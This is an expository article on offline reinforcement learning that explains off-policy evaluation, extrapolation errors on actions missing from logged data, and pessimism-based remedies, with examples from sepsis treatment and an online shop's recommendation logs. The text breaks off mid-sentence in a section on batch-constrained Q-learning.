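# Why policies learned from logged data fail on unsupported actions, and what this means for aligning language models

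## Learning a policy from records of past decisions

Offline learning trains a decision rule from a fixed record of past decisions, with no chance to try an action and see what happens. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. Hospitals, shops and advertisers keep large records of their decisions and the outcomes, and in many of these settings experiments are slow, expensive or dangerous. Offline learning aims to use such a record to find a better rule than the one that produced it. Its characteristic failure is to produce a rule that favours actions the record hardly contains, so nobody can tell from the record whether those actions work.

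### The setting, in a hospital and in a shop

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They adjust both as the patient's condition changes. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a learning problem, using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients divided into four-hour intervals. The *state* is a summary of the patient in one interval, drawn from 47 features such as vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is one of 25 dose combinations, made from five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor. The *reward* is zero until the last interval, then +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.

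A *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward from following it, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the sepsis data, the average stay is 13 intervals, γ is 0.95 and 21% of patients died, so the value of the doctors' policy is roughly 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21) ≈ 30.

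The *behaviour policy* is the policy, human or machine, that made the decisions in the log. In the hospital it is the mixture of guidelines, habit and judgement the doctors applied, and nobody recorded how likely the doctors were to make each decision.

A shop's website is a simpler case. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released logs from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion retailer. The state is what the site knows about a visitor, the action is which of up to 80 items to show in a slot, and the reward is a click. Each display is a complete episode, which makes this a contextual bandit. Because the behaviour policy is software, the company could supply the probability of every display along with the result. For seven days in November 2019, it ran two policies side by side. One picked items at random. The other, Thompson sampling, showed an item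 more often the stronger the evidence so far that it was the best. In the campaign that covered all items, visitors clicked on 0.35% of the items shown by the random policy and 0.50% of those shown by Thompson sampling.

An action has *support* in a state if the behaviour policy takes it there with non-zero probability. In practice, the action also has to appear often enough for an estimate. The random policy at ZOZOTOWN gives every item support for every visitor. In the hospital, support depends on how finely patients are described. Gottesman and colleagues at one point sorted patients' conditions into 750 clusters, which with 25 doses makes 18,750 combinations. Their cohort supplies roughly 250,000 decisions, or about 13 per combination if doctors spread their choices evenly. But doctors treat most of the sickest patients aggressively, so the log contains almost no data on what happens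 when such a patient gets no treatment.

In online reinforcement learning, the current policy acts, is updated on the results, and then acts again. Off-policy learning reuses data that another policy collected, often an earlier version of the same one. Most off-policy methods still collect new data while they train, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, whereas in offline learning the dataset is fixed. A learner that can act will eventually try an action it overrates and add the disappointing result to its data, but an offline learner has no way to get that correction.

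Hospitals usually have to learn a policy from past records. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a half-trained policy, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in health care, still describes live evaluation as rarely feasible because of the risk. Developers therefore have to use old records to evaluate a new policy as well.

### Three ways to evaluate a policy that nobody has run

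Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do using data logged under another. This is hard because the log records only the result of the action taken. If a shopping site showed a visitor a coat, we can't look up whether the same visitor would have clicked on a pair of shoes.

The most direct remedy is a *fitted outcome model*. An analyst trains a model $\hat r(s,a)$ to predict the reward of action $a$ in state $s$, then averages its predictions over the actions that the new policy $\pi$ would take in the $n$ logged states:

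$$\hat V_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat r(s_i,a)$$

When decisions span many steps, the analyst also models how states follow one another, or fits long-run value directly. These estimates are stable because every record contributes to the fit, but they are only as good as the model. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, note that the fitting usually takes no account of the new policy, so the model may be accurate mainly for choices the new policy never makes. The model's error on actions that the data do not cover is called extrapolation error, and the analyst cannot determine its size from the data. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly object that model-based estimates in general have a bias that is hard to quantify.

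*Importance weighting* does without a model of outcomes. It takes the rewards that people actually observed and reweights them, so that the log resembles one the new policy would have produced. For a record $i$ with $T_i$ steps, the importance weight is the ratio of each logged action's probability under the new policy $\pi$ to its probability under the behaviour policy $\beta$, multiplied over the steps:

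$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\beta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},\qquad \hat V_{\text{IW}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i$$

where $R_i$ is the total discounted reward in the record. Suppose a new shop policy gives some jacket a probability of one half, and the random policy gave it one in 80. Each logged display of the jacket then gets a weight of 40, because the new policy would show it 40 times as often.

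This estimate is correct on average if the behaviour probabilities are right and every action the new policy might take has support. Dudík and colleagues explicitly assume the support condition. When it fails, the formula still produces an estimate, with no sign of the problem. Unsupported actions never appear in the sum, so the estimate treats them as if they all earned zero. Whether zero is a low or high reward depends only on the choice of reward scale.

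Even with full support the estimate can swing wildly, because a few records may carry enormous weights. The usual repair is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This self-normalised form always gives an estimate within the range of the observed rewards. It is slightly biased in small samples, though the bias vanishes as the data grow, and *Balanced off-policy evaluation in general action spaces* (2019) describes it as trading this small bias for lower variance. In the one-step case, it also effectively gives unsupported actions the average reward of the supported ones instead of zero, though that value is no better justified.

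When rewards arrive along the way, their weights can also use fewer ratios. A reward at step 3 cannot depend on the action at step 7, so its weight needs only the first three ratios. This helps little in the sepsis problem, where the only reward comes at the end.

The *doubly robust* estimate combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct the model's mistakes. For a single step it reads:

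$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(s_i,\pi)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r(s_i,\pi)$ is the model's average prediction over the actions $\pi$ might take. If the model is accurate, the differences in the second term average out to zero and bad weights do no harm. If the weights are accurate, the second term removes whatever error the model makes. Hence the name: the analyst has two chances to be right.

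Jiang and Li extended the idea to records with many steps by working backwards from the end. Start with $V_{T+1}=0$, and at each earlier step compute

$$V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio for that one step, $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the model's estimate of the value of taking the logged action and then following $\pi$, and $\hat V(s_t)$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the actions $\pi$ might take. The estimate is the average of $V_1$ over all records. A good $\hat Q$ makes the term in brackets small, so large ratios add less variance. Even a perfect $\hat Q$ cannot remove the randomness in how patients respond, and Jiang and Li show that the variance can stay large in that case.

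The doubly robust estimator does not help with actions missing from the log either. Its correction term includes only logged actions, so its estimate for an unsupported action is just the model's prediction.

Two further conditions apply to everything above. First, the state has to include whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors reacted to something the record omits, the analyst can mistake the severity of an illness for the effect of a drug. Second, the analyst should not evaluate a policy on the same records that produced it. Jiang and Li require separate data for the evaluation, because otherwise even the unbiased methods are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The shop knows $\beta$ exactly, but a hospital analyst has to estimate it from the doctors' choices. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warn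 that errors in that estimate bias the doubly robust method too.

### How many records really count

Take a deterministic policy that agrees with clinicians at 80% of steps, which sounds like a cautious departure from practice. Its importance weight is zero for any record with even one disagreement, because the policy gives the logged action a probability of zero at that step. If agreement is independent from one step to the next, the chance that a 13-step record matches in full is 0.8¹³, or about 5.5%. The other 94.5% of the records drop out of the estimate. (Independence is a simplification. If agreement is higher for some patients than for others, full matches become more common.)

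Real figures are similar or worse. Gottesman and colleagues held back 3,855 patients for testing. They tried the policy that always takes the doctors' most common action in each state, which is as close to the doctors' behavior as a deterministic policy can get. On average, the treatment of 167 patients (about 4%) matched this policy throughout, compared with 25 patients for the policy they had learned.

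Those 25 patients are also unrepresentative, with stays averaging 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 in the full data. This is expected because shorter records are more likely to be kept. At 80% agreement per step, a four-step record is kept 41% of the time. The estimate therefore depends on a few patients, most of whom left intensive care alive or died there within a day.

Weights are usually unequal rather than simply zero or not, and analysts then summarise them with an *effective sample size*:

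$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 4 for four records with equal weights, and 169/103, or about 1.6, for four records with weights 10, 1, 1 and 1. Gottesman and colleagues use the same term for the number of non-zero weights, which is never smaller than the formula's result.

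*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, derives the formula by comparing variances to find how many direct draws from the target distribution would be as precise as the self-normalised estimate. The derivation treats the spread of the outcomes as unrelated to the weights, so that the result depends only on the weights. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, think the derivation involves so many approximations that the result is hard to defend even as a rough one, though it is still widely used because it is simple.

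The effective sample size can also fail to reveal unsupported actions. If a one-step policy puts half its probability on an action that was never logged and otherwise copies the behaviour policy, every logged record gets a weight of exactly one half. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the full size of the log, even though the log contains no evidence about half of the policy's decisions. So although a low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, a high one doesn't prove that the log supports the policy's actions.

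In recent medical work the effective sample size is mostly low. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis policy in which a language model proposes doses and a separate value model chooses among them. The policy's effective sample size on 500 test patients was 1.9. The value model pulling the policy away from the doctors' choices does not fully explain this, because a small network trained only to imitate the doctors reached just 2.46. Small differences compound over many steps, so a ratio of 1.5 at each of ten steps produces a weight of 58.

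The effective sample size can be small even when each record is short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug choices for 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with just two decisions per patient, and got an effective sample size of 0.21% of the cohort, fewer than a hundred people. Doctors had given 59% of the patients the most common of six treatments and under 2% the rarest, so few records match a policy that usually chooses other treatments.

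The shop is far better off. A deterministic policy tested against the random log would match about one display in 80, or about 17,000 of the 1.37 million displays in the main campaign. At the log's average click rate, those displays would include around 60 clicks. That is a small but usable sample, and it comes from all kinds of visitors.

A language model is also a policy, with prompts as states and responses as actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, has a chapter that describes training language models in these terms. Training on a stored set of human preferences between responses is an offline problem, like the hospital's.

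No estimator can supply the result of an action that nobody took, so the evidence on this failure has to come from several sources. Theory comes first because it explains why training steers a policy towards actions the log does not cover. Retrospective records show what learned policies recommend for real patients, but not what would have happened if those recommendations had been followed. Simulations provide the missing outcomes, but only for simulated patients and users. Live tests give the most direct evidence, but they are the scarcest. Language models come last, with the question of how much of the earlier evidence applies to them.

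## Theory: why optimising an estimate favours unsupported actions

A learner that ranks actions by estimated value can rank an action first because it is good or because its estimate is too high. When the log contains few examples of that action, an inflated estimate is often the more likely explanation. Inflated estimates have four causes: selection among noisy estimates, models that supply values where there are no data, bootstrapping (computing one estimate from another), and the complete lack of information about actions nobody took. These causes usually occur together, but more data of the same kind reliably fixes only the selection problem.

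### Selection among noisy estimates

Suppose a hospital has 25 treatments for one condition, and all its patients are in the same state. One treatment is common, with 1,000 records and a true survival rate of 50%. The other 24 are rare, with 4 records each and a true survival rate of 40%. An analyst estimates each treatment's survival rate by the share of its recorded patients who survived. Each of these estimates is correct on average.

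The estimate for the common treatment has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so it will almost certainly fall between 45% and 55%. The estimate for a rare treatment can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The chance that at least 3 of its 4 patients survived is

$$4(0.4)^3(0.6)+(0.4)^4=0.1536+0.0256=0.1792$$

and the chance that none of the 24 rare treatments does this well is $(1-0.1792)^{24}$, or about 0.9%. So about 99% of the time at least one rare treatment shows 75% or better, and an analyst who picks the highest estimate picks a worse treatment. On average the winning estimate is about 86%. The patients who then get the winning treatment survive 40% of the time.

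Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the alternative with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. If three alternatives are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This error shrinks as the real differences between the alternatives grow. It averages 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart, according to a correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which revised the first figure from 0.22. The analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

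In the hospital example, the problem is worse because some estimates are much noisier than others. If all the estimates were equally noisy, the highest one would still be inflated, but the best treatment would be the most likely to have it. Here the standard error is 24 points for a rare treatment and 1.6 for the common one, so the highest estimate nearly always belongs to one of the treatments with the fewest records.

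More records solve this problem. With 400 records per rare treatment instead of 4, the chance that any of them has a higher estimate than the common one falls below 1%. The analyst can also pull each estimate towards the average of its group, which is roughly what hierarchical Bayesian analysis does. Smith and Winkler use this method, as does a similar 2007 paper mentioned in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The rare treatments have 96 records between them, with about 40% survival overall, and their results vary no more than chance would produce. A rare treatment with 3 survivors out of 4 therefore gets an estimate not far above 40%. This method would also lower the estimate for a truly excellent treatment in the group.

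### Values where there are no records

A table with one entry per state and action has a blank wherever the log has no record. But patients described by 47 features have too many possible states to list in a table, so analysts train a function, usually a neural network, that produces a value for any state and action, including unsupported actions.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) gives a small example of this failure. An agent moves between two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and can take action $a_0$ or $a_1$ in each. Taking $a_1$ in $s_0$ earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The best policy takes $a_1$ in $s_0$, which leads to $s_1$, then takes $a_0$ to return to $s_0$. The log contains exactly these two moves. The learning method estimates an action's value by averaging over records of the same action, with more weight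 on records from similar states.

The estimates for the two logged moves are exactly right, at $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or 5.26 and 4.74 when γ = 0.9. But each action has only one record, so the average for that action is the same in both states. The method therefore also values $a_1$ at 5.26 in $s_1$, which is higher than the 4.74 it gives the correct action. The resulting policy takes $a_1$ in both states, although $a_1$ earns no reward in $s_1$.

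This example has no noise, the log comes from the best possible policy, and the estimate for every logged move is perfect, so the failure comes entirely from how the method generalises.

Neural networks generalise in ways that are harder to trace, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as prone to overconfident predictions on unfamiliar actions. Fujimoto and colleagues add two milder sources of error. First, when the log has only a few records of an action, they may misrepresent what usually follows it. Second, training weights each decision by how often it occurs in the log, so the network fits the old policy's decisions best, even though the new policy may choose differently.

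A method has to generalise to learn anything, because no two patients are identical. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* also cites newer work in which limited, controlled extrapolation beyond the data improved results.

### How one false value spreads

Q-learning is a standard method for estimating long-run value. $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and making the best choices afterwards. For each logged step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the method moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

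$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The reward and the next state come from the log, but the next action $a'$ is chosen by taking the maximum over every available action, including those that no doctor took in $s'$.

Suppose a patient passes through three states under the doctors' usual treatment, with the same final reward as in the sepsis data (+100 or −100). In the last state, the usual treatment saves 80% of patients, so its value is 80 − 20 = 60. If the network assigns a value of 90 to a dose that no doctor gave in that state, then with γ = 0.95 the target for the doctors' treatment in the middle state becomes 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, when it should be 0.95 × 60 = 57. In the first state, the target becomes 81.2 instead of 54.2.

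Nobody tries the dose, so no observed outcome lowers the estimate of 90. The estimates for common, well-recorded decisions are now wrong as well. The error shrinks by only 5% per step, so about half of it would remain after the 13 intervals of an average stay. The training loss does not reveal the error, because the network can match all of these targets perfectly.

The estimates can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum favours those that are too high. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this also happens in online Q-learning, but that in the offline setting the selected action may also lie outside the data. Levine and colleagues note that only the actions can be unfamiliar during training, because all the states come from the log. Unfamiliar states appear later, when the policy runs and its actions lead to states the old policy rarely visited.

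Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the spread as a bound:

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\zeta_k$ is the gap between the estimate after round $k$ of training and the true optimal value, and $\delta_k$ is the gap between that estimate and the target it was trained to match in round $k$. Each round adds new fitting error to a discounted share of the worst error from the previous round. Training directly reduces $\delta_k$ only for logged actions, so $\delta_k$ can stay large for all the others.

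With a neural network, the estimates can also grow without limit. The same parameters produce all of them, so raising the estimate for a logged action may also raise the estimate for an unlogged action in the next state, which raises the target again. Suppose the unlogged estimate is always 10% higher than the logged one, the reward is zero and the discount factor is 0.95. Each round of updates then multiplies both estimates by 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, and after 100 rounds they are about 80 times as large.

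### What no amount of data can settle

Suppose a treatment would save 90% of patients in one hospital and 10% in another, and the hospitals are otherwise identical. Because no doctor in either hospital gives the treatment, their logs are statistically identical. No method can tell from a log which hospital it came from, so any method will recommend the treatment equally often in both. Statisticians call this non-identification, meaning that the data are compatible with both survival rates no matter how many records are collected.

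A learning method still assigns a value to an action that isn't in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table, run on a fixed log, converges to the correct values for an altered problem, in which every unlogged action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. Suppose the table starts at zero and the logged treatments save 40% of some very sick group. Those treatments are worth 40 − 60 = −20, so the learned policy chooses an untried treatment, which still has a value of zero. If the table had started at −100, the policy would choose a logged treatment instead.

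Fujimoto and colleagues and *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) both point out that reweighting the log does not help either, because the log has no records of the missing action to reweight.

What can help is an assumption from outside the data. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, assumes that values change smoothly, so that the error at a new point depends on how far it is from the data. If neither the true value nor the estimate can change faster than a rate $L$, and the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at the nearest logged point, a distance $d$ away, then

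$$|\hat Q(s,a)-Q(s,a)|\le\varepsilon+2Ld$$

$L$ is difficult to set because a log of moderate doses cannot show how sharply survival falls just above the highest one. A limit on how steep that fall can be has to come from pharmacology or a trial.

### Why an agent did worse than the one that supplied its data

Fujimoto and colleagues ran three tests on Hopper-v1, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network estimates values and another learns to output the action with the highest estimate. In the *final buffer* test, an agent practised for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, and a new agent then learned from the complete record. In the *concurrent* test, two agents learned at the same time from the same growing record, but only one acted. In the *imitation* test, an agent learned only from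 the record of a million steps taken by a trained expert. Each test used five random seeds.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that supplied its data in all three tests. In the concurrent test the gap was large in every trial, although both agents used the same algorithm on the same data. The value estimates were unstable or diverged, and in the imitation test the agent quickly began taking actions the expert never took.

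The concurrent result makes sense because the data correct the acting agent's mistakes but few of the passive agent's. The two networks start from different random values, so they overrate different actions. When the acting agent overrates an action, it takes that action and the bad result is recorded. When the passive agent overrates some other action, usually nobody takes it, so the data contain no result that would correct the estimate.

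*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) reproduced the effect on 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. On four of the games, the researchers also let the passive agent learn partly from its own actions. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the agent's training data was its own and disappeared when half was, as the explanation predicts.

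Ostrovski and colleagues also tested how much bootstrapping contributes to the failure. When they trained the passive network on targets computed by the acting network, its values stopped inflating, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. In another test, they copied a well-trained agent and trained the copy on data generated by the frozen original. The copy quickly got worse, even when it learned from observed total rewards, without bootstrapping. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure, but that the main cause is a network extrapolating from data that do not cover the relevant actions. The failure could therefore also occur in a one-step problem like the shop's, which involves no bootstrapping.

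Kumar and colleagues had given bootstrapping a larger role. They trained an actor-critic algorithm on expert data from HalfCheetah-v2, a simulated two-legged runner. The learned policy's actual returns were negative while its estimated values were enormous, and more expert data didn't fix this. They varied the amount of data but not the bootstrapping, so the result fits either account. Their clearest evidence that errors spread comes from a small grid, where the logged agent mostly walks to the wrong corner. Standard Q-learning carried large errors from the rarely visited squares into the well-recorded ones.

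Their comparison of datasets is more directly relevant to support. They collected a million steps each from random, half-trained and near-optimal policies in four simulated robot tasks. A standard algorithm often did well on the random data and failed on the near-optimal data. This fits the view that coverage matters more than the quality of the demonstrations, because a random policy tries a wide range of actions, while an expert's record contains few mistakes to learn from. Fujimoto and colleagues likewise found that ordinary DDPG could learn from 5,000 random steps in two toy tasks small enough for random behaviour to cover.

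The failure occurs in tasks with a short list of possible actions as well as in robots with continuous movements. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari games, using data from a single policy, and the algorithms did worse than that policy.

This failure is not inevitable. Levine and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts with an ordinary Q-learning method, although further practice still improved it considerably. Ostrovski and colleagues contrast their results with successful offline learning on Atari from logs of 200 million steps, and suggest that the size of the log explains the difference. This explanation is compatible with Kumar's finding that more data did not help, because more records from one expert add few new actions, whereas a log of an agent's whole training includes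 its early mistakes.

### Two other problems that look similar

A learned policy can also recommend the wrong action when every option has plenty of support. One cause is *confounding*, the problem described earlier in which doctors react to something the record omits. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill, and doctors can see the difference but do not record it. A drug raises survival from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 85% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The drug improves survival in both groups, but survival in the log is 49% with the drug and 70% without it. Both options have ample support, and more records of the same kind would make these figures more precise without correcting the comparison.

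Extrapolation is enough to produce this failure, even without confounding. In the Hopper experiments, the acting agent chose its actions from the recorded state plus random noise, so nothing hidden could have influenced both action and outcome. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) attributes the difficulty of learning from another policy's data to unobserved confounders, which may be right for many hospital logs but cannot explain the Hopper results.

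The other problem is a *wrongly chosen reward*, where the estimates may be accurate but measure something other than what the hospital wants. Trying the neglected actions at random would fix extrapolation and confounding, but it would not fix the reward.

These problems often occur together in medical studies. Riachi and colleagues discuss a sepsis policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Its reward penalised high organ-failure scores, which made aggressive treatment look bad because the sickest patients received it. The log also had no untreated severe cases to show that doing nothing might be worse.

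In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Space*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) guarded against extrapolation by keeping their policy close to doses that doctors had given. But they built the reward by hand from organ-failure scores, blood lactate and survival, and chose the weights after trying several settings. As evidence for the policy, they report that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the recommended ones. Confounding could produce the same pattern, because doctors may depart furthest from the recommended doses when a patient is doing badly in ways that aren't recorded.

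## Theory: what pessimism and support constraints guarantee

An offline learner has two main defences against inflated estimates. *Pessimism* means ranking actions or policies by a lower bound on their value instead of by the estimate. A *support constraint* restricts the learned policy to actions that the data cover. Both have mathematical guarantees, but only under conditions that hospital records often don't meet.

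### A lower bound for each treatment

In the example with 25 treatments, the common treatment has 1,000 records and saves 50% of patients, while the 24 rare ones have 4 records each and save 40%. An analyst who picks the highest estimate nearly always picks a rare treatment. Suppose the analyst instead scores each treatment by

$$\hat r-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat r$ is the share of its $n$ recorded patients who survived. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded outcomes, the true survival rate is at least this high with probability at least $1-\delta$.

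| Treatment | Estimate | Bound, δ = 0.05 | Bound, δ = 0.05/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, 500 of 1,000 survived | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Rare, 4 of 4 survived | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Rare, 3 of 4 survived | 0.75 | 0.14 | −0.13 |

Even a rare treatment whose patients all survived now ranks below the common one. About 46% of logs contain at least one such rare treatment, but it would rank higher only if fewer than 427 of the common treatment's 1,000 patients survived. That is more than four standard errors below the expected 500.

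The last column corrects for the number of comparisons. At δ = 0.05, each bound can be too high in up to 5% of logs, so with 25 treatments, a log could contain more than one bad bound on average. A single bad bound can make a rule that picks the highest bound choose the wrong treatment. Dividing δ by 25 keeps the chance of any bad bound to at most 5%. The correction lowers the common treatment's bound by less than two points, because the bound depends on δ only through a logarithm.

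The drawback is that good treatments also need a lot of evidence. With the corrected bound, a treatment that really saves 55% of patients would need about 280 records before it typically beat the common one.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use almost the same rule with a slightly larger penalty. For an action with no records, they set the estimate to 0 and subtract 1, so its bound is −1, below that of any well-recorded action. This bound replaces the arbitrary starting value that determined whether ordinary Q-learning chose such an action.

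### Coverage of one policy or of every policy

The proof that pessimism works is short. Suppose every estimate $\hat r(a)$ is within a margin $b(a)$ of the true value $r(a)$, and let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest lower bound. Then for any other action $a$,

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a)-b(a)\;\ge\;r(a)-2b(a)$$

The first step holds because the lower bound is valid, the second because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound, and the third because the estimate for $a$ is at most $b(a)$ below the true value. The learner therefore loses at most $2b(a)$ compared with choosing $a$, however uncertain the estimate for $\hat a$ was.

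For an analyst who picks the highest estimate, the same steps give a loss of at most $b(a)+b(\hat a)$. The second margin belongs to whichever action happens to win, so the guarantee is only useful if every action has a small margin. In the hospital, margins that hold in both directions for all 25 treatments with 95% confidence are 6 points for the common treatment and 93 for a rare one. The pessimist is guaranteed to finish within 12 points of the common treatment, and the other analyst within 99. (The actual losses are almost always 0 and 10.)

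Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a single number for each policy. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy π spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the log with that state and action. The coefficient $C^\pi$ is the smallest number for which

$$d^\pi(s,a)\le C^\pi\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

A policy that always gives the common treatment has a coefficient of 1,096/1,000, or about 1.1. The coefficient is 274 for a policy that always gives one particular rare treatment, and infinite for one that always gives an unlogged treatment. *Single-policy coverage* means that $C^\pi$ is modest for one good policy, and *all-policy coverage* means that it is modest for every policy the learner might choose. The random log at ZOZOTOWN has all-policy coverage with a coefficient of at most 80, because ZOZOTOWN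 showed each of the 80 items equally often to every kind of visitor.

With $N$ records and $|A|$ actions, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic choice satisfies

$$r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\le 2\sqrt{\frac{C^*\ln(2|A|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, once $N$ is large enough. Here $a^*$ is the best action and $C^*$ its coefficient. The same analysis lets the learner compete with any other action that the log covers. Picking the highest estimate has no such guarantee. For any log size from 500 records up, they construct a problem in which the best action supplies over 90% of the records on average and the highest estimate still leads to an average loss of almost 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

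Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to decisions with $H$ steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It estimates the value of each action in each state, subtracts a penalty, written $\Gamma_t(s,a)$ for step $t$, and takes the action with the highest result. The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the estimation error in every state and action at every step. The loss compared with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is then at most

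$$V^{\pi^*}(s)-V^{\hat\pi}(s)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1)+\dots+\Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big]$$

The average runs over the states and actions that the optimal policy would reach, so gaps elsewhere in the log do no harm.

To prove this, Jin and colleagues split the loss of any learned policy into three parts. The first, which they call *spurious correlation*, arises because the policy and the estimation errors come from the same data, so the policy favors actions whose values are overestimated. Subtracting Γ makes every estimate too low or exactly right, so this part can no longer add to the loss. The second part is uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, which no method can remove. The third comes from failing to choose the action with the highest estimate, which the algorithm avoids by construction. The argument also works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so if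 the log does not cover the optimal policy, the guarantee still holds relative to the best policy the log does cover.

Coverage in this sense is easier to achieve than a large effective sample size, because importance weights multiply over a patient's whole stay, while $C^\pi$ compares one state and action at a time. A policy can be well covered even if no patient followed its recommendations from beginning to end, because the learner can combine the early part of one record with the late part of another. This is valid only if the recorded state contains everything relevant about the patient's past.

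### Is pessimism really the best choice?

The strongest theoretical challenge to pessimism comes from Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They study one-step problems. They fix the number of records for each action, which can differ between actions, and judge each rule by its worst loss over all problems with those counts. By this standard, the rules that choose the action with the highest lower bound, the highest estimate or the highest upper bound are equally good, up to a logarithmic factor. In the worst problems, the best action may be the one with the fewest records, and no rule can reliably detect that.

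They also show that no rule is best in every individual problem. If doctors have thoroughly recorded several bad treatments and neglected the good ones, a pessimistic rule picks a bad treatment and an optimistic rule picks a good one. This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' guarantee, which is weak when the log contains little data on the best action.

Xiao and colleagues nevertheless offer two reasons to prefer pessimism. First, optimism does better only when the log covers the bad actions and misses the good ones, which is the rarer situation. If one of 25 treatments, chosen at random, has plentiful records and the others have one each, their guarantee for pessimism is better than their guarantee for optimism with probability at least 96%. Second, pessimism is optimal by a new standard they propose, which compares each rule's loss with how hard it is to estimate the best action's value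 in that problem. But this standard tolerates large losses when the best action has few records, so adopting it partly assumes that pessimism is better. In hospitals, that assumption is reasonable if doctors mostly avoid bad treatments, but much less so for a new drug that few of them have tried.

### Methods that restrict the available actions

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* changes one thing in ordinary Q-learning: the maximum includes only actions that appear in the log for the next state. In the version with a table, Fujimoto and colleagues use the target

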